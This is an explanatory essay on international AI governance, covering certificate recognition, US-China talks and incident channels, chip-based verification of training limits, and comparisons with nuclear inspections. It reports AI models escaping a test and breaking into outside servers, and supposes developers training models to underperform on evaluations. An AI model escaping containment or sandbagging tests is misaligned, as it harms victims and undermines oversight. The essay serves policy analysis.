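A certificate covers one version of a product. For example, one Common Criteria certificate in the sec-certs database applies to version 24.2R2 of Juniper's router software on a named device and runs from June 2026 to June 2028. A developer might add several new filters to a hosted AI model in that time. If every change required a full review, developers might delay security fixes to avoid losing their certificates.

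France and Germany have partly solved this problem for ordinary IT products. Both offer certifications with a fixed testing time, and ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement* commits the two countries to accepting each other's results. AI testers could likewise spend two or three days rerunning the most important tests on a changed model. They could also approve some kinds of change in advance. A developer might be allowed to strengthen a filter at any time if it reported the change, but would need a new review before giving the model more tools or training it further on hacking.

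Frequent updates strengthen the economic case for recognition. Suppose each of the twelve models has six important updates a year, and checking each update takes a tenth of the work of a full review. Ten countries working separately would do the equivalent of 72 extra full reviews a year, while a shared system would need 7.2. Without recognition, many countries would probably not check the updates at all.

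### Countries outside the club

A recognition agreement among ten rich countries could raise barriers for everyone else. Under the Trager plan, a small exporter in an uncertified country could lose its customers because of the AI in its supply chain, even if the exporter had done nothing dangerous. Starting with a small club is quicker and makes it easier to share secrets, as Trager and colleagues note, but outsiders may see its rules as less legitimate.

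The Common Criteria lets countries join without a testing system of their own. Bangladesh and Cyprus joined in 2025 as "certificate consumers", which accept other members' certificates but don't issue any. An AI agreement could offer the same status, which would give Bangladesh the results of reviews it could not afford to run. Bangladesh would also need the right to request tests in Bengali and to be warned when a member invoked the emergency clause, because otherwise it would be accepting decisions based on other countries' risks.

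Trager and colleagues would go further and let their proposed organisation inspect companies for governments that ask for help. There is a modest precedent in aviation. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local staff, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. Such help costs little compared with building an AI institute from nothing, but richer members would have to lend testers, whom they already struggle to hire.

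## Can agreements reach rivals, and not only allies?

A recognition agreement among ten friendly countries would leave out China, where Moonshot and Z.ai publish some of the most capable open-weight models. Anyone in the member countries could still download these models, whatever the members had decided about them. The United States and China are not going to accept each other's security reviews soon, but rivals can make useful agreements that need much less trust.

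### Five things rivals could agree on

| Agreement | What each side reveals | How cheating might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | That something went wrong, and roughly what | The victim finds damage that nobody warned it about |
| Shared definitions | Where it draws its lines | Its published rules don't match the agreed wording |
| Common test methods | Test tasks, scoring and perhaps results | The other side tests the released model itself |
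| Minimum limits | A policy, sometimes a military one | Mostly through spies, defectors and accidents |
| Verified limits | Where its AI chips are and what they are doing | Inspectors find records that don't add up |

Rivals would have to give up the least under an agreement to notify each other of AI incidents. In July, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. If models escaped a test in a Shanghai laboratory and broke into the servers of a hospital in Ohio, American officials might take it for an attack by the Chinese state. Chinese officials could call within the hour to tell them that nobody had ordered it and which internet addresses to block. China would have to admit an embarrassing failure, but it would not have to hand over any model weights or test methods.

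A government might prefer to keep quiet about an AI incident. In 1986, Swedish monitors detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident, and governments adopted a convention on early notification five months later. A break-in by an AI model leaves traces on the victim's computers, but these may not show whose model was responsible, so a government would have a better chance of concealing it than the Soviet government had of concealing Chernobyl.

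A notice also has to reach the right person. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket launch in January 1995, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Calls between rivals help only if the other side accepts them. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined the call.

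The two governments could also agree on definitions. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected the first talks to cover basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. China's draft export rules use a model's size, the number of operations used to train it and whether it ranks in the global top ten, while the American review uses a secret hacking score. A small model that is very good at hacking might therefore count only under the American test, while a huge model that is bad at it might count only under the Chinese one. The Americans would probably have to publish part of their definition to reach an agreement. Cheating is a minor worry at this stage, because a definition doesn't forbid anything by itself.

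Sharing test methods can give away dangerous knowledge, since a good hacking test can also teach hacking. Rivals could start with public tasks and an open-weight model that both can run. A developer could still cheat by training its model to do badly on the test, or by submitting a weaker version. The other side could catch this by testing the released model, but the two sides don't have equal access. American testers can download Kimi K3, while Chinese testers can't download GPT-5.6 and OpenAI refuses to serve customers in China. Chinese testers would have to trust American results or find a way around OpenAI's restrictions. Neither side could check a model that the other had never released.

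A minimum limit is a promise not to do a specific thing, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons. Without inspections, such a promise can fail badly. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which Western governments did not properly understand until a senior scientist defected in 1989. But an unverified promise is worth having when each side would want to keep it anyway, as with nuclear launch, because no president wants software to start a nuclear war. A promise not to train models for hacking would be much weaker, because a government that secretly broke it would gain an advantage.

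### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* traces this to different aims. China seemed to treat the talks as part of steadying the whole relationship, while the United States seemed to treat them as a specialised way to manage security risks.

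In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese officials met in New York on 20 September to prepare for the next summit. They discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

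Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September, and this time each government published a list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, in which the seventh item sets up an AI dialogue and promises "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet has nearly the same wording, but it says the next exchange will take place "by November" where the Chinese list says "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though the Chinese list calls it AI throughout.

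The differences between the two lists matter much less than the vagueness they share. Neither defines an incident, so if an American model broke into a Chinese bank and nobody called, the United States could say it had not considered the event serious enough. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear what would justify using the channel. By 17 November, public statements still had not explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

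Even a loosely defined channel may be a reasonable start. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told ThePrint that results were likely to be limited but that a place to share observations and monitor incidents together would be important. In the same article, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said Chinese officials worry that the United States may not regulate its most advanced models enough.

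In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent went further, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Sharing test methods would move the two countries to the third row of the table above. Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

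Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure AI "always remains under human control". This was Xi's own statement, not a joint one. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on guardrails, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention one. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

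The strongest claim came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from that interview. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the second is that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picked its own target during an operation ordered by a human would break the first version but comply with the second. Neither government put either version in writing after the meeting, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither has explained how the agreement would work.

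| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| An AI dialogue | Written, September | Written, September |
| A channel for incidents | Written, September | Written, September |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Not in Xinhua's September or November text |
| Keeping AI under human control | Bessent's speech, 10 November, as a topic for the talks | Written in November, as Xi's own view |
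| Humans in military AI decisions | Bessent on television, 20 November | Not in Xinhua's November text |

So the two governments have jointly committed to little more than talking and setting up a way to warn each other. They may not have talked much yet. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention the AI dialogue session that China had promised for November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

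### How could one rival check on another?

Verifying limits requires some physical evidence, and chips are the best candidate. Training a large model takes thousands of them, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, described a way to use this in 2023. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments keep a register of who owns each advanced AI chip.
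2. While a chip is training a model, it occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a code calculated from the weights, and nobody can work backwards from it to the weights themselves.
3. The developer keeps a full record of the training, including the data and the code.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their fingerprints.
5. The developer has to show that its records account for those fingerprints. In a secure facility, it repeats a short stretch of the training to prove that the records are real.

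A random sample can be small and still expose cheating. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them, or 2 per cent, for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 150 chips at random, and a check always exposes a chip that took part, they will catch the run about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup>).

But the country could use unregistered chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At the practical rate, 20,000 of them would take about 145 days to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in both the American rule of January 2025 and the Chinese draft. They would draw about 28 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. A satellite could photograph the building but couldn't show what the chips were computing. Inspectors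 would need other evidence, such as purchase records, electricity bills and tips from employees.

Each side also has to trust that the chips' reports are accurate. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip the company sold there, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. American inspectors would have similar doubts about a Chinese chip that monitored itself. The two countries could instead attach separate monitoring devices to the chips, after both had examined the devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists six largely independent approaches to verification, which also include whistleblower programmes. It concludes that a combination could eventually work, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or properly tested against attack.

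Even perfect monitoring of chips would show only how much computing power a model used, which is a rough guide to what it can do. If better methods halved the computing power needed each year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in 2026 would take about an eighth of that in 2029, well under the limit. The two governments would have to negotiate a lower limit every year or so.

The two countries might also limit how models are used, by agreeing that nobody may offer a model to the public until testers have examined it. Inspectors could then compare the tested model's fingerprint with the fingerprint of the model running on the company's servers. If the developer had changed even a single weight, the fingerprints would differ. This is a much more modest goal than finding secret training runs and might be achievable sooner, but it covers only servers that inspectors are allowed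 to check.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

People who propose AI inspections often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. They compare a country's records with the material present, put seals and cameras on stores, and take swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared work. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough to possibly make a bomb, so inspectors know roughly how much missing material to look for.

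Like uranium, AI chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. Model weights don't resemble uranium, because someone can copy a model and leave the original in place, while stealing 25 kilograms of uranium leaves the store 25 kilograms short. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Weights also leave no traces for a swab to pick up, and no amount of them separates a harmless model from a dangerous one.

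Someone who inspects a frontier model closely may learn exactly the information a competitor would pay for, whereas nuclear inspectors can often do their job without learning how to build a weapon.

AI inspections would also differ politically from nuclear ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, only volunteer some civilian sites. In AI, they would be asking to inspect each other, so a better comparison is the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, while inspectors from each side watched and counted. That worked because inspectors could learn a good deal about the threat by counting missiles and little about how to design them, whereas they would learn almost nothing about the threat by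 counting AI models.

The treaty is still encouraging in one respect, because the two sides agreed to intrusive inspections while thousands of their nuclear warheads were aimed at each other. To reach that agreement, they needed something that both could count.

### What the wider forums can do

China and the United States belong to some larger groups that discuss AI, and other governments have proposed more. None of these groups can order a country to stop a model or let one in.

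The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. The resolution, which leaves out military uses, asks them for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American officials called the panel an overreach. The panel can still give countries without their own testing institutes a shared account of the evidence, but it would have difficulty describing the most advanced models without help from American companies.

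China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in July 2025 and stressed access to AI for developing countries. The same day, the Chinese government published an action plan that called for sharing information about threats and building systems for testing risks. These aims overlap with those of Western governments. But China would host the organisation and probably have the most influence over it, much as the United States does in Pax Silica.

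Under the G7's Hiroshima process, developers answer a questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations reported in the first round in 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but no Chinese laboratory. The OECD doesn't audit the answers, so a company could describe a safety process that it rarely follows. The reports are still useful because a regulator or journalist can later compare them with what the company did.

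The newest proposal came from Britain on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

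| Forum | Members | Powers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 individual experts | None over states or companies | A yearly report on the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | None | Discussion and a summary by the chairs |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation (proposed) | Open to all, with a focus on developing countries | No power to inspect in the 2025 proposal | Cooperation, training and perhaps shared rules |
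| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | The OECD publishes answers but doesn't audit them | Public reports by companies |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 countries, if they agree | Not yet decided | Planned for 2027 |

The G20 is a promising place for the British plan because it includes the United States, China, India and Russia but is much smaller than the UN. It works by consensus, so any one of them can block or weaken the text. Human control should be easy to agree on, since Xi has already endorsed it and Bessent has claimed an agreement on a military version. Disclosure and independent checks will be harder. Trump objected to global regulation eleven days before Burnham's announcement, and China has not let foreign testers examine unreleased models either. A compact that kept human control but dropped the checks would be easy to sign, but it would leave every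 national veto in place.

### Allies first, or everyone?

Rasser would begin with American allies, and Trager and colleagues also see advantages in starting with a small club. One reason is that a government would be foolish to send a detailed jailbreak report to a country whose hackers might use it. British and American testers have shared such work since 2024. Allies also control much of the supply chain for advanced chips, so a small group could enforce its rules on others. Bessent argued more bluntly on CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using.

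Missile export controls offer some evidence that agreements can reach rivals. The G7 countries set up a group to limit missile exports in 1987. It now has 35 members, including Russia, which joined in 1995. China applied in 2004 and is still not a member, though it has promised to follow some of the group's rules. So a group that starts with allies can grow to include a former enemy, but it can also go decades without the country that matters most.

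People who want a wider agreement point to nuclear export controls. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the leading exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to control their sales, and the Soviet Union was one of the seven founders. The United States needed its Cold War rival in the group because the Soviet Union could sell the same equipment. Open-weight models put China in a similar position today, because American and British rules for Fable 5 do little to stop a hacker who can download the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

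The other complaint is that these agreements exclude many countries. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them, while seven countries belonged to all. Many of the 118 already use cheap Chinese models. If a Western club refused to accept products made with those models, these countries might well join a Chinese club, which would lead to two sets of tests and two lists of approved models.

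This fear is plausible, but nobody has shown that a shared security test would worsen the split between the two blocs, which are already forming over chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the November meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The test's effect would depend a lot on its design. China would have little to object to if the club running the test published its methods and let others use them. Punishing outsiders, as the import ban in Trager and colleagues' plan would, is much more likely to provoke a rival club.

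Governments can partly avoid choosing between allies and rivals, because the information that has to stay among allies is mostly different from the information rivals need. The United States can exchange jailbreaks with Britain, keep them from China, and still exchange warnings with China about runaway models. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such warnings while the White House was asking American companies to keep new models away from British testers, so Washington has not consistently worked with its allies before turning to rivals.

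The hardest cases arise when a rival needs secret information to protect itself. If American testers found that Kimi K3.1 Pro could break into a particular kind of power station, they would have to decide whether to tell Beijing. If they did, Chinese engineers might fix their own power stations, and Moonshot might improve its next model, but the Chinese military would also learn about a weakness in other countries' power stations. American officials could share the fix and withhold the method, although the experiment with Firefox showed that a model can sometimes work out an attack from the fix alone.
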